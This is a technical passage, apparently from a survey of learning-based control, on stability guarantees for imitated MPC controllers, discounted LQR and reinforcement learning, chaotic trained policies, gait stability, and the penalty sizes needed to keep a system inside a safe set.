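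The error bound has to hold at every state the loop can reach. If it holds only for |x| ≤ r, the state is guaranteed to stay in that interval only when 0.9r + e ≤ r, or e ≤ 0.1r. The learner with gain 0.15 had data up to r = 0.1 and erred by as much as 0.015 there, above the limit of 0.01. The learner with gain 0.6 also exceeds the limit, although its loop is stable, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

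Engineers apply this idea mainly to model predictive control. Like the planner in the cartpole experiments, a predictive controller uses a model to make a new plan at every step. It searches for the plan that minimizes its objective while respecting limits on states and actions. This can be too slow for fast machines or cheap processors, but a network that copies the result takes a fraction of the time.

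In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) first redesign the expert to tolerate any action error up to a chosen size η. Its plans must keep a margin from the limits, and the margin widens with each planned step because an error now can push later states further off course. In their example, a simulated chemical reactor with an unstable operating point, the margin reaches about 27% of the allowed range by the end of a 180-step plan. The redesigned expert tolerates an error of up to 0.0051 on this reactor, whereas an earlier robust design would have tolerated at most 10⁻⁴¹, an accuracy no trained network could achieve.

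The second part is a statistical check. Hertneck and colleagues start the reactor from random states with the network in charge, and compare the network's action with the expert's at every step. A run passes if the difference never exceeds η before the state enters a small region around the target, where a simple linear controller with a known guarantee can take over. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the true pass rate can fall below the observed one. With confidence 1 − δ, p runs and an observed rate μ̂, the true rate is at least

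μ̂ − √(ln(2/δ)/(2p)).

Of the 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed. With δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.0087, and subtracting it from the pass rate shows with 99% confidence that at least 99% of random starts lead to a stable run within the limits. The network took 3 milliseconds per action, compared with 0.71 seconds for the planner, but the whole procedure took about 500 hours on a desktop computer. The guarantee does not identify which starts make up the up to 1% that may fail, and it applies only to starts drawn from the distribution used in the check.

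A run can fail this check even when the controller works. In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a sharper inequality to certify a pass rate of at least 90.5% on an unstable plant with two states. Yet when they ran the controller from 500,000 random starts, every run converged without breaking a limit. Zero failures in that many independent runs puts the failure rate below about 6 in a million with 95% confidence, which is stronger evidence than the certificate. The certificate is so much weaker because it counts a run as failed whenever the network strays too far from the expert, even if the plant still converges within its limits.

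### A bound for every state

A different argument replaces sampling of runs with a bound over the whole region of operation. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, use Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most that its output can change per unit change in its input. Let L₁ be the constant for the expert and L₂ the constant for the network, and suppose that the two differ by at most ε_D at every training state. Take any state x, with a training state at most δ away. Between the two states the expert's action changes by at most L₁δ and the network's by at most L₂δ, so at x the two actions differ by at most

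ε_D + (L₁ + L₂)δ.

If the expert tolerates an error of ε, a spacing of δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L₁ + L₂) between training states is enough. The designer can calculate this spacing before training from target values for ε_D and L₂, then check that the trained network meets them.

The example in the 2025 paper does not test the theorem. Two networks learned to balance a pendulum from 350 training states by copying an expert controller that had no margin for error. Both balanced the pendulum but exceeded its speed limit. For the better network, L₂ was 208, and 350 points cannot cover the region with gaps δ smaller than 0.15. With these values, the theorem would allow a torque error of more than 30 newton-metres, about three times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

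In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) applied the full procedure to a simulated drone moving vertically and to a reactor whose state is four chemical concentrations. For the reactor, they estimated L₁ as 3.15 and kept L₂ below 3.5 during training. With ε = 0.05 and ε_D = 0.01, the spacing δ came to 0.006, which required 6.4 million training states. In 100 test runs, the largest error was 0.00086, far below the permitted 0.05, and the network was about 35 times faster than the planner.

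| Study and plant | Tolerated action error | Full range of the action | Training states | Share of starts or states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hertneck and colleagues, two-state reactor | 0.0051 | 2 | 1.6 million | at least 99% of starts, with 99% confidence |
| Yu and colleagues, unstable two-state plant | 0.00026 | 4 | about 6 million | at least 90.5% of starts, with 99.999% confidence |
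| Alsmeier and colleagues, drone | 3 newtons | 60 newtons | 1.2 million | all states where the expert is smooth, if the estimate of L₁ is right |
| Alsmeier and colleagues, four-state reactor | 0.05 | 0.5 | 6.4 million | all states where the expert is smooth, if the estimate of L₁ is right |

The condition in the last two rows is a weakness. The layers of a network give a provable upper limit on L₂, but for the reactor Alsmeier and colleagues only estimated L₁, by comparing the expert's actions at slightly shifted states at 10,000 places. If the expert's action changes faster between those places, the bound may fail there. A predictive controller can also change its action abruptly where a different constraint takes effect, and near such a boundary the closest training state may lie on the wrong side. The theorem therefore requires a training state that is close enough and in the same smooth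 region, which dense sampling alone does not ensure.

The other limitation is that the number of training states needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At the reactor's spacing and width, a plant with eight variables would need roughly 40 trillion training states, the square of 6.4 million.

A uniform error bound also cannot guarantee exact convergence, because it permits an error at the target itself. In the running example, the state converges to zero if the error shrinks with the state, so that |d| ≤ c|x| with c below 0.1. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026) gives a similar condition for a network that outputs a whole plan, based on how much more that plan costs than the best one. Suppose that the plan respects all limits, that the excess cost is at most η|x|² + β, and that each step costs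 at least q|x|², with η below q. Under standard assumptions on the predictive controller, the state then approaches a neighbourhood of the target whose radius is proportional to √β, and it converges to the target if β is zero. This condition allows differences from the expert that add little cost, but it is hard to verify because there is no formula for the cost of the best plan. Wang and colleagues bound the excess with a branch-and-bound search that relies partly on sampled states, and they acknowledge that the resulting probabilistic bound does not by itself prove stability.

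### Training inside the loop

All these methods train the network on recorded states and deal with feedback separately. Another option is to train the network in the loop from the start, so that its loss depends on how its actions affect the plant. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025) compared the two approaches using recurrent networks with 100 neurons each and the same initial weights. The networks had to push a moving mass so that it came to rest at a target. They received only its position, so they needed memory to estimate its velocity.

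One network trained on the simulated mass in runs of 50 steps, and its loss was the mean squared distance from the target state. The other, the student, learned to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network that already controlled the mass. The student's training did not use the mass, and the teacher received random numbers in place of position readings. Ger and Barak tested both networks on the mass throughout training.

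At first, the student's training loss and its loss in the loop fell in much the same way. Then, while the training loss was still falling, the loss in the loop rose to a sharp peak and later recovered. The training loss fell by about a factor of ten, while the loss in the loop fell by a factor of about ten thousand. The training loss alone would have given little sign of either the failure or the recovery.

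Approximating each network by u = −k₁ × position − k₂ × velocity helps explain the difficulty. The loop is then stable exactly when 0 < k₁ < k₂ and 2k₂ < 4 + k₁. A controller that responds only to position has k₂ = 0, so it cannot satisfy the first condition. It pushes the mass back towards the target, but the mass is still moving when it gets there, and each overshoot is larger than the last.

The network trained in the loop also went through an unstable stage. It first learned to push against the position, which lowered the loss over 50 steps but produced growing oscillations. Its loss then levelled off until the network learned to infer velocity from past positions and the loop became stable. Both networks finished with similar gains. The loss used for training in the loop responded to unstable controllers, but Ger and Barak found that with runs of finite length it initially favoured quick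 correction at the expense of long-term stability.

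## Does maximising reward make the loop stable?

Reinforcement learning also trains a controller inside the loop. If the rewards are the negatives of one classical cost function, the optimal controller always stabilises the plant, provided certain conditions hold. Practical rewards often break these conditions by discounting the future, covering only a short horizon, or leaving out part of the state.

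### When the optimal cost is a Lyapunov function

The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the controller that minimises a quadratic cost on a linear plant. In the running example, let each step cost x² + 10u². The first term penalises distance from the target and the second penalises effort. Let V(x) be the lowest possible total cost from state x, summed over all future steps without discounting. This total is the cost of the current step plus the lowest total from the next state:

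V(x(t)) = x(t)² + 10u(t)² + V(x(t+1)).

Moving terms across gives

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) = −(x(t)² + 10u(t)²).

V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it falls at each step by the cost of that step. V is therefore a Lyapunov function, and the optimal loop converges. Vernade and colleagues give the same derivation for linear plants with any number of states.

Assuming a value function V(x) = Px² and minimising over u gives P = 1 + 14.4P/(10 + P), whose positive solution is P = 6.86. The optimal gain is k = 1.2P/(10 + P) = 0.488 and the loop factor is 0.712.

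So far only the optimum is known to be stable, and a learner tries many other gains on the way. From x = 1, the gain k has total cost

(1 + 10k²) / (1 − (1.2 − k)²)

if k lies between 0.2 and 2.2. Outside that range the state does not shrink and the sum is infinite. The cost is 10 at k = 0.3, 72 at k = 0.21 and 702 at k = 0.201, so it climbs steeply towards the edge of the stable range. If an update lowers a finite cost, the new cost is also finite, and so the new gain also stabilises the plant. Gradient descent that starts at a stabilising gain, with steps small enough to lower the cost each time, never leaves the stable range.

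*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) proves that gradient descent reaches the optimal controller, even when the learner has no model and estimates the gradient from runs. This needed proof because, with several states, the cost is not a convex function of the gains, and descent on a non-convex function can stop at a poor solution. The proof assumes a finite starting cost, so someone must first supply a stabilising controller. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), a survey, reports that from such a start the number of exact gradient steps grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, and that later methods can start without a stabilising controller.

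A simulator can only run for a finite time. Over 50 steps from x = 1, the unstable gain k = 0.15 gives a total cost of about 1,560. This is high but finite, so the cost no longer forms a barrier at the edge of the stable range. Training on runs of fixed length can therefore pass through unstable controllers, as it did with Ger and Barak's network.

### Discounting and short horizons

With a discount factor γ, the lowest total cost satisfies V(x(t)) = ℓ(t) + γV(x(t+1)), where ℓ(t) is the cost of the current step. Rearranging gives

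V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) = [(1 − γ)V(x(t)) − ℓ(t)] / γ.

With a discount factor γ, the total discounted cost V falls from one step to the next only if the current step's cost exceeds (1 − γ)V. This threshold is 1% of V at γ = 0.99 and half of V at γ = 0.5.

In the running example, the optimal controller fails this test at γ = 0.5. There V(x) = 2.73x², and half of that, 1.36x², exceeds the current step's cost of 1.21x². The state grows by 5.6% a step and its square by 11.5%, but discounting halves the weight of each successive step, so the total discounted cost stays finite.

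| What the controller minimises | Optimal gain k | Loop factor |
|---|---|---|
| All future cost, undiscounted | 0.488 | 0.712 |
| All future cost, discount 0.99 | 0.482 | 0.718 |
| All future cost, discount 0.8 | 0.356 | 0.844 |
| All future cost, discount 0.5 | 0.144 | 1.056 |
| Cost up to two steps ahead | 0.225 | 0.975 |
| Cost up to one step ahead | 0.109 | 1.091 |

The last two rows describe a predictive controller that minimises the undiscounted cost over a short horizon. It stabilises the plant with a two-step horizon but not with a one-step horizon. If the designer adds 6.86x² to the cost of the final state, a one-step horizon is enough, because that term represents the cost of all later steps.

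The loop is unstable if the discount factor γ is below 10/17, or about 0.59. This threshold rises with the penalty on effort, from 0.16 when the weight on u² is 1 to 0.80 when it is 100. For a one-dimensional plant whose state grows by a factor a per step, with this kind of cost, the threshold is always below 1/a. The common choice of γ = 0.99 can therefore make the loop unstable only if the state grows by less than about 1% a step, and even then only under a very heavy penalty on effort. Such slow growth per step is normal for robots, which act many times a second. At 100 actions a second, an error that grows by 1% a step doubles in 0.7 seconds.

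A stable plant can also become unstable under its optimal controller. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give this example:

x₁(t+1) = −0.97x₁ + 2u, x₂(t+1) = 3.88x₁ + 0.97x₂ − u, with stage cost 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u².

Without control, the plant settles. When the discount factor γ is 0, future rewards have no weight, so the optimal controller does nothing and the loop is stable. For γ from 0.02 to 0.12, the optimal loop is unstable, and at 0.1 the state grows by about 2% per step. Above 0.12 the loop is stable again. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.05 to make the controller more far-sighted would therefore make the loop unstable.

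### Tests and repairs for a discounted optimum

Computing the eigenvalues of a linear loop shows whether it is stable, but this requires knowing the plant's equations. A learner that estimates V without a model needs a test based on V. One such test requires the current step's cost to exceed (1 − γ)V, but it can be far too strict. In the two-state example, it certifies stability only for discount factors of 0.97 and above. The loop is also stable at many lower discount factors, but V is not a Lyapunov function at those values.

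de Brusse and colleagues prove stability under a different condition, without requiring V to fall at every step, and this certifies discounts from 0.30 upwards. They also give an exact test: the loop is stable if and only if V becomes a Lyapunov function after the addition of some quadratic term, which may be negative in places. That test recovers the true range, but it uses the matrix of the closed loop, which a model-free learner does not have.

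When the optimal gain is unstable, the same paper looks for a stabilising gain as close to it as possible. It replaces this hard problem with a convex one whose solutions are guaranteed to stabilise the plant. From the starting state (1, 1), the cost was within 0.1% of the optimum at every discount factor. A second method, which minimises an upper bound on the cost, gave a cost up to 30% above the optimum. A third method starts from any stabilising gain and updates it repeatedly, mixing the usual improved gain with the previous one in proportions that keep the loop stable. The cost never rises from one update to the next.

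In the running example, the stabilising controllers with the lowest cost are the ones closest to instability. At γ = 0.5, the unstable optimum has a cost of 2.73 from x = 1. Stabilising gains have costs above 2.80, and the cost falls towards 2.80 as k approaches 0.2, where the loop stops converging. The expert's gain of 0.3, which shrinks the state by 10% a step, has a cost of 3.19, or 17% more than the optimum. A designer who wants reasonably fast convergence has to specify it separately or use a larger discount factor.

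Discounting can also help find a first stabilising controller. Scaling the state at step t by γ^(t/2) turns the discounted problem into an undiscounted one for a damped plant, whose loop factor is √γ times the original. The discounted cost is therefore finite whenever √γ(1.2 − k) lies between −1 and 1. At γ = 0.5 the cost is finite even with no control, so learning can start from k = 0 and reach k = 0.144. That gain does not stabilise the real plant, but its cost is finite for every discount factor up to 0.89. The learner can therefore move to γ = 0.8, where the optimal controller has a loop factor of 0.844 and stabilises the real plant.

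Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods*, extend this method to controllers that measure only part of the state. They prove that the extended method finds a stabilising controller of the form u = −Ky, where y is the measurement, if one exists. This is harder than with full measurements because the stabilising gains may form several separate regions, and descent may stop at a suboptimal point. Their method therefore searches for a gain where the cost is nearly flat, and raises the discount factor by an amount calculated from the current cost.

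*Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (de Brusse, Granzotto et al., 2024) analyses an algorithm for nonlinear plants that alternates between computing a policy's cost and improving the policy. The first policy must have a finite discounted cost but need not be stabilising. If the discount factor is high enough and a low stage cost implies that the state is settling, the algorithm produces stabilising policies after a number of rounds that can be calculated in advance. Under random disturbances, exact convergence is usually impossible. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (2025) instead proves that if the discount factor is close enough to 1, the state keeps returning to a region around the target under near-optimal policies, a property called recurrence.

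### What the reward leaves out

Even without discounting, the optimal controller may leave the loop unstable if the cost function does not penalise the instability. Suppose the running example has a stage cost of 10u², with no penalty on x. The optimal controller then applies no input, so the total cost is zero and the state grows by 20% a step. The LQR theorem excludes such costs by requiring detectability, which means that any motion that does not die away by itself must affect the cost.

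Many practical rewards, such as those for forward speed, energy saved or product sold, need not depend on whether any particular state settles. The optimal controller may still make the loop stable, because instability often reduces the reward, but maximising the reward does not guarantee stability unless the controller's architecture already rules out instability.

Some algorithms can also miss a stable optimum when the reward is well chosen. Value-based methods learn the value function V by adjusting a network until it satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state equals the cost of the current step plus the value of the next state. In the running example with stage cost x² + 10u², this equation has two solutions of the form V = Px², with P = 6.86 and P = −1.46. The second satisfies the equation even though it cannot be a true cost, since costs are never negative,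 and it gives an unstable loop with a factor of 1.405.

*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves that, under standard conditions, the Bellman equation for a linear plant with n states has at least (2n)!/(n!)² solutions, only one of which stabilises the plant. For ten states that is at least 184,756 solutions. In the paper's test on a two-state plant, an ordinary network trained until its mean squared Bellman error was below 0.0001 converged to an unstable solution, and the state diverged. The solution the network reached depended strongly on its initial weights.

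Their remedy is to represent V with a network that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever its weights. Only a V that is a Lyapunov function can then satisfy the undiscounted equation. On a simulated drone, the resulting controller had a cost of 8.64, compared with 362 for an earlier method. The remedy suits tasks with a resting point, but You et al. note that it does not fit locomotion. They also note that methods that adjust the policy directly avoid false solutions.

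Another option is to write the convergence requirement into the reward. A control Lyapunov function is a function V that some available action can always reduce by a given fraction. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use the stage cost

βV(x) + ρ max(0, V(x(t+1)) − (1 − λ)V(x(t))),

which penalises the value of V and any failure to shrink it by the fraction λ. They prove that the optimal policy makes the state converge exponentially near the target for every discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Write J for the optimal discounted cost. A controller that shrinks V by λ at every step never pays the second penalty, so J ≤ βV/(1 − δ(1 − λ)). The current step costs at least βV, which is therefore at least (1 − δ(1 − λ))J. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives J(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − λ)J(x(t)), so J is a Lyapunov function.

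This cost has no effort term, whereas in the running example the effort penalty made a low discount factor dangerous. Olkin and colleagues also cover the effort penalties that engineers add in practice, and they used the reward to train a humanoid robot to walk. The theorem applies to the optimal policy, which training may not reach, and it requires a valid V for the plant, which is hard to find for a humanoid.

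An approximate V can still help. In *Robust Machine Learning for the Control of Real-world Robotic Systems*, Westenbroek (2023) designed such functions from simplified models and added them to the rewards of several robots. In simulation, a four-legged robot carrying an unknown load learned best with this reward at a discount factor of 0, whereas the ordinary reward worked best at 0.99. A simulated five-link biped learned a stable gait from 40,000 steps of data with the added term, but with the ordinary reward it tracked its gait less accurately even after 620,000 steps.

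### Stable, but with almost no margin

A loop that is stable in the design may still fail if the real plant differs slightly from the model. When the controller measures the whole state, LQR tolerates large differences. In the running example with k = 0.488, the loop stays stable if the motor is anywhere from 0.41 to 4.5 times as strong as expected. In continuous time, every LQR loop tolerates any strength above half the expected value.

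This guarantee disappears if the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. The optimal controller for a linear plant with a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, known as the LQG regulator, applies the LQR gain to an optimal state estimate. Its loop is stable on the plant assumed in the design, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that LQG regulators have no guaranteed stability margins.

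The counterexample has two states, a disturbance w that affects both, and a noisy measurement y:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w, ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + noise.

Let q be the weight on (x₁ + x₂)² in the cost, with a weight of 1 on u², and let σ be the strength of the disturbance relative to the measurement noise. Define f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the motor is m times as strong as the controller assumes, stability requires

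1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

A motor 5.6% too strong makes the loop unstable when q = σ = 1, and an excess of 0.09% is enough when q = σ = 1,000. No choice of q and σ raises the tolerance for excess motor strength above 6.25%.

The cost does not measure this weakness, because it averages over noise on a plant whose motor has exactly the assumed strength. Doyle proposed designing the estimator as if extra disturbances acted on the plant. This gives up some optimality on the assumed plant, but it can largely restore the LQR margins in this example if the disturbances enter where the motor acts.

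Reinforcement learning has the same weakness when it trains on a single simulator with incomplete measurements. Westenbroek describes the usual practice for four-legged robots as training on many randomly altered versions of the simulated robot. The return then reflects those changes, but only as an average over the versions used in training.

### High reward and chaotic motion

The examples so far have simple, known optimal controllers. To see what trained networks do, Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly two nearly identical runs drift apart. The measure is the largest Lyapunov exponent,

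λ = the long-run value of (1/t) ln(separation at step t / initial separation), for a very small initial separation.

In the running example, the Lyapunov exponent equals the logarithm of the loop factor's magnitude. It is −0.105 for the expert and +0.049 for the unstable learner with k = 0.15. Nearby runs converge if the exponent is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. The motion is chaotic if the largest exponent is positive but the sum of all the exponents is negative, in which case nearby runs separate but stay within a bounded region.

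Young and Pugeault trained three algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, three times each on seven simulated tasks without noise. From each of 20 starting states per policy, they shifted the state by 0.0001 and tracked the separation over 1,000 steps. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the three simplest tasks, which were moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging the pole up. Every algorithm produced chaos on the four walking, running and standing tasks. The results for Dreamer V3 are below. The highest possible reward is 1,000.

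| Task | Reward | Largest exponent per step | Steps for a small difference to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 0.033 | 21 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 979 | 0.025 | 28 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | 781 | 0.015 | 47 |
| Walker, stand | 973 | 0.169 | 4 |
| Walker, walk | 949 | 0.161 | 4 |
| Walker, run | 646 | 0.135 | 5 |
| Cheetah, run | 738 | 0.034 | 21 |

The standing walker has the second-highest reward and the largest exponent. On the cart-pole tasks under Dreamer V3, nearby states moved apart while their rewards converged. The pole kept moving within a region where every position earned a high reward, so the reward did not reflect that the states failed to converge.

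In the walking and running tasks, chaos could also affect the return. When Young and Pugeault changed the initial torso angle of an SAC-controlled walking robot by 0.0005 degrees, the runs separated after about 50 steps and their total rewards differed noticeably. The average return was high, but some initial states close to good ones led to low returns.

They then added a penalty to Dreamer V3 on the differences between three possible futures predicted by the algorithm's own model. The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks (from 0.169 to 0.065 for the standing walker, for example), but became negative only for the point mass. Rewards were similar overall. In tests with noisy measurements, the penalty improved the return on four of six tasks.

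Later measurements are few and cover other kinds of tasks. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports exponents that peak at about −0.004 for a trained navigation agent and describes its motion as locally stable. At that rate, a small difference between trajectories takes about 170 steps to halve, and the paper's own guide lists values near zero as a possible sign of instability.

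*Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (2026) studies policies that turn or move an object to a target pose. The policies did not output exactly zero at the target, so the paper subtracts a constant of magnitude up to 0.17 from their actions. A policy with such an offset may settle near the target instead of at it, which makes little difference to the return.

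### The stability of a gait

One reply to the chaos results is that a running robot should converge to a limit cycle, a motion that repeats after each stride, rather than to a fixed point, where it would have stopped running. A gait is orbitally stable if the robot returns to this cycle after a small push, even if it ends up slightly ahead of or behind its original schedule.

Engineers test this by recording the state once per stride, for example each time a certain foot lands. The Poincaré return map takes each recorded state to the next, and a repeating gait is a fixed point of this map. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) states that the gait is orbitally stable if and only if every eigenvalue of the linearised return map has magnitude below 1. For example, if a single number describes the deviation from the gait and each stride multiplies it by 0.9, the deviation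 shrinks by a tenth with every stride.

The reply accounts for why a good gait's largest exponent is not negative, but not for why it would be positive. On a stable limit cycle, a robot slightly ahead of schedule stays ahead by the same amount, which gives an exponent of zero, and all other deviations shrink. Exponents of 0.03 to 0.16 mean that nearby strides move apart. The reply also does not cover the standing walker, which could have held still. Its reward depends on the height and angle of the torso, so a robot that keeps shifting its legs can score as well as a motionless one.

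Whether a policy finds a stable gait depends partly on the reward. *Dynamics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Agile and Energy-Efficient Locomotion* (2026) compared two rewards for a flying robot that hops on a springy leg. The standard reward, based on position and speed, produced hops that varied widely from one to the next, even after training had fully converged. A reward based on the energy of the hop, which encouraged thrust while the spring was extending, produced a tight, repeating cycle. The small variation between consecutive jumps suggests orbital stability but does not establish how large a push the robot can recover from.

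Trained gaits can also be regular without repeating exactly. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) found that a Half-Cheetah policy moves through recognisable phases in a nearly periodic order. This fits the positive Lyapunov exponents that Young and Pugeault measured for a cheetah, because a chaotic motion can pass through the same phases on every stride while its details vary.

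In *HALO*, Werner, Esteban and colleagues (2026) estimated return maps directly for trained policies. They simulated a paddle that bounces a ball, a hopping robot and a Unitree G1 humanoid, all controlled by reinforcement learning, and recorded the state just before each impact. They used these records to train a latent model, of the kind that Lutkus and colleagues study, to predict the state at the next impact. A Lyapunov function for this small model gave a region of attraction, which a decoder translated back into states of the full system. The predicted stability and region boundaries agreed with the full simulations.

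Werner and colleagues' theorem transfers stability from the small model to the robot only for states that the encoder represents exactly. For other states, they assume that the robot quickly returns to the set the encoder can represent. The method can therefore show which pushes the robot is likely to recover from with a trained gait, but it does not prove recovery.

Orbital stability may also be more than an application needs. A walker whose strides never settle into a cycle can still keep its torso above a safe height indefinitely, which is enough if the specification only forbids falling.

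## Can a reward say "never leave this set"?

A specification that only forbids falling requires forward invariance. But a return is a sum over steps, so gains at some steps can outweigh a violation at another. Suppose a warehouse robot receives a reward of 1 for each parcel and −10 for each collision. A run with 50 parcels and one collision scores 40, which beats a careful run with 30 parcels and no collision. Only the careful run satisfies a specification that forbids collisions.

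The obvious remedy is to raise the penalty for leaving the set until no gain can outweigh it. Whether a large enough penalty exists depends on the plant, the discount factor and the other rewards.

### The states a controller can hold

If the action in the running example is limited to 0.1 in either direction and the allowed set is |x| ≤ 1, full force can cancel the plant's outward drift only up to |x| = 0.5. Further out, the distance from 0.5 grows by 20% a step even under full force. A run that starts at 0.6 leaves the allowed set at step 9, and a run from 0.51 leaves at step 22.

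The viability kernel of the allowed set is the range from −0.5 to 0.5, where a controller can keep the system in the set forever. States between 0.5 and 1 are allowed, but from them the system will eventually leave the set whatever the controller does. A controller that only checks whether the next state is allowed will therefore react too late.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the plant starts at 0.5, each action incurs a penalty of |u| with a discount factor of 0.9, and the run ends with a penalty p if the state leaves the allowed set. Holding the state at 0.5 takes a push of 0.1 at every step, for a total discounted penalty of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. With no action, the state moves through 0.6, 0.72 and 0.864 to 1.037, so the run ends at step 4 with a discounted penalty of 0.9⁴p = 0.656p. Taking no action gives a lower total penalty than holding the state if p is below 1.52.

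A slightly better plan is to push by 0.0213 at the first step and then stop pushing. The state reaches exactly 1 at step 4 and leaves the set at step 5, for a cost of 0.0213 + 0.590p. This is less than the cost of holding as long as p is below 1.66. Above that, every plan that leaves the set costs more than holding, so the optimal controller stays at 0.5 forever. A smaller penalty is enough when the state starts nearer to zero.

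Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that such a threshold exists for a broad class of plants. The plant must be deterministic, the rewards bounded and the starting state inside the viability kernel. The theorem also assumes that from any state outside the kernel, every controller fails within some fixed number of steps T. Then there is a finite p* such that, for every penalty above p*, all optimal controllers avoid failure and earn the highest return that any safe controller can. Raising the penalty further does no harm. In discrete time, the paper gives

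p* = [R_out (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min] / γ^T.

Here R_out is the highest reward outside the kernel, R_leave the highest reward for an action that leads outside it, and R_stay the lowest reward for an action that keeps the state inside. V_min is the lowest return that the best safe controller gets from any starting state in the kernel. The proof works because a doomed run incurs the penalty within T steps, so the penalty lowers the value of every doomed state by at least γ^T p. A large enough p therefore makes leaving the kernel worse than staying in it.

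The formula's penalty is sufficient but can be larger than necessary. If the state in the running example always landed at least 0.01 outside the kernel when it left, T would be 22 and the formula would give 11.3, about seven times the penalty needed.

### When no penalty is enough

The unmodified running example violates the assumption about T, because a state that starts just outside 0.5 can take arbitrarily long to fail, depending on how close to 0.5 it starts. This matters at low discount factors. At γ = 0.5, holding the state at 0.5 lowers the return by 0.2 in total. If a controller skips the first push and then uses full force, the state leaves the allowed set at step 10. Its actions lower the return by about 0.1 and the penalty p lowers it by a further p/1,024, which together come to less than 0.2 for any p up to about 100.

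For discount factors γ below 1/1.2, or about 0.83, no finite penalty p makes holding the state optimal. If the first push falls short by ε, the controller saves ε, and full force afterwards delays failure by about ln(0.5/ε)/ln 1.2 steps. Discounting over that delay shrinks the penalty roughly in proportion to ε^k, with k = ln(1/γ)/ln 1.2. When γ is below 1/1.2, k is greater than 1, so the saving exceeds the discounted penalty if ε is small enough, and a larger p only requires a smaller ε. At γ = 0.9, k is 0.58 and the threshold of 1.66 still applies.

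Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that smooth models often predict unbounded times to failure, but argue that real machines often do not behave that way. They suggest changing the model near failure so that it predicts a bounded time.

Even when the time to failure is bounded, the penalty may need to be very large. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but a badly designed reward gives it 1 per unit of time while it falls. With their settings, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, 39 if it takes three and 295 if it takes five. It is therefore better to penalise the first state from which the crash is unavoidable than the crash itself, if the designer can recognise that state.

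The other rewards affect the threshold too. In the same paper's simplified satellite problem, failure means crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the only reward is for resting at the target orbit, any positive penalty for failure is enough. A reward for being near the right distance, whatever the speed, raises the threshold to 111, because the satellite can collect it even when failure is unavoidable. A penalty for high speed and fuel use raises it to 136, because some safe manoeuvres need both. *ROSARL* (2023), which looks for the smallest penalty that gives safe policies, has a four-state example in which penalising safe behaviour also raises the threshold. The optimal policy enters the unsafe state under a penalty of 1, to avoid the negative reward for waiting, and stays out only when the penalty exceeds 2.

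The theorem allows a designer who knows none of these quantities to choose a huge penalty, but it concerns exact optima. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can hamper exploration and make the problem numerically ill-conditioned. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network approximates the value function, because changing the network's value for doomed states can also change its value for viable ones. Penalties can still work well in practice. The paper cites a benchmark in which penalty methods found controllers that met the constraints and outperformed algorithms designed for constrained learning.

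### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps safety separate from reward. A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a plant by its states, its actions and the probability of each next state. In the constrained version, the controller maximises its expected return while keeping the expected total of a separate cost below a limit. If failure has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and costs are not discounted, the limit is the highest acceptable probability of failure.

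A penalty cannot reliably replace such a limit. In a simplified version of an example from Massiani and colleagues, a controller chooses once between a safe action with reward 0 and a risky action that gives reward 1 and then leads to failure. If the probability of failure is limited to 10%, the best controller takes the risky action with probability 0.1. If a penalty p for failure replaces the limit, a controller that takes the risky action with probability θ has an expected return of θ(1 − p). The best controller then always takes the risky action if p is below 1 and never takes it if p is above 1. At p = 1, every θ gives the same return, so a learner may settle on 0.1 or on any other value, including 1, where failure is certain.

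A limit on expected cost is also weaker than a constraint at every state. A limit of 0.01 allows 1% of runs to fail completely. If the cost is discounted, the limit can even allow every run to fail, as long as they fail late. In the running example, if the first push at x = 0.5 falls short by 0.0002 and every later push uses full force, the state leaves the allowed set at step 44. At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost of that certain failure is 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097, which is within the limit.

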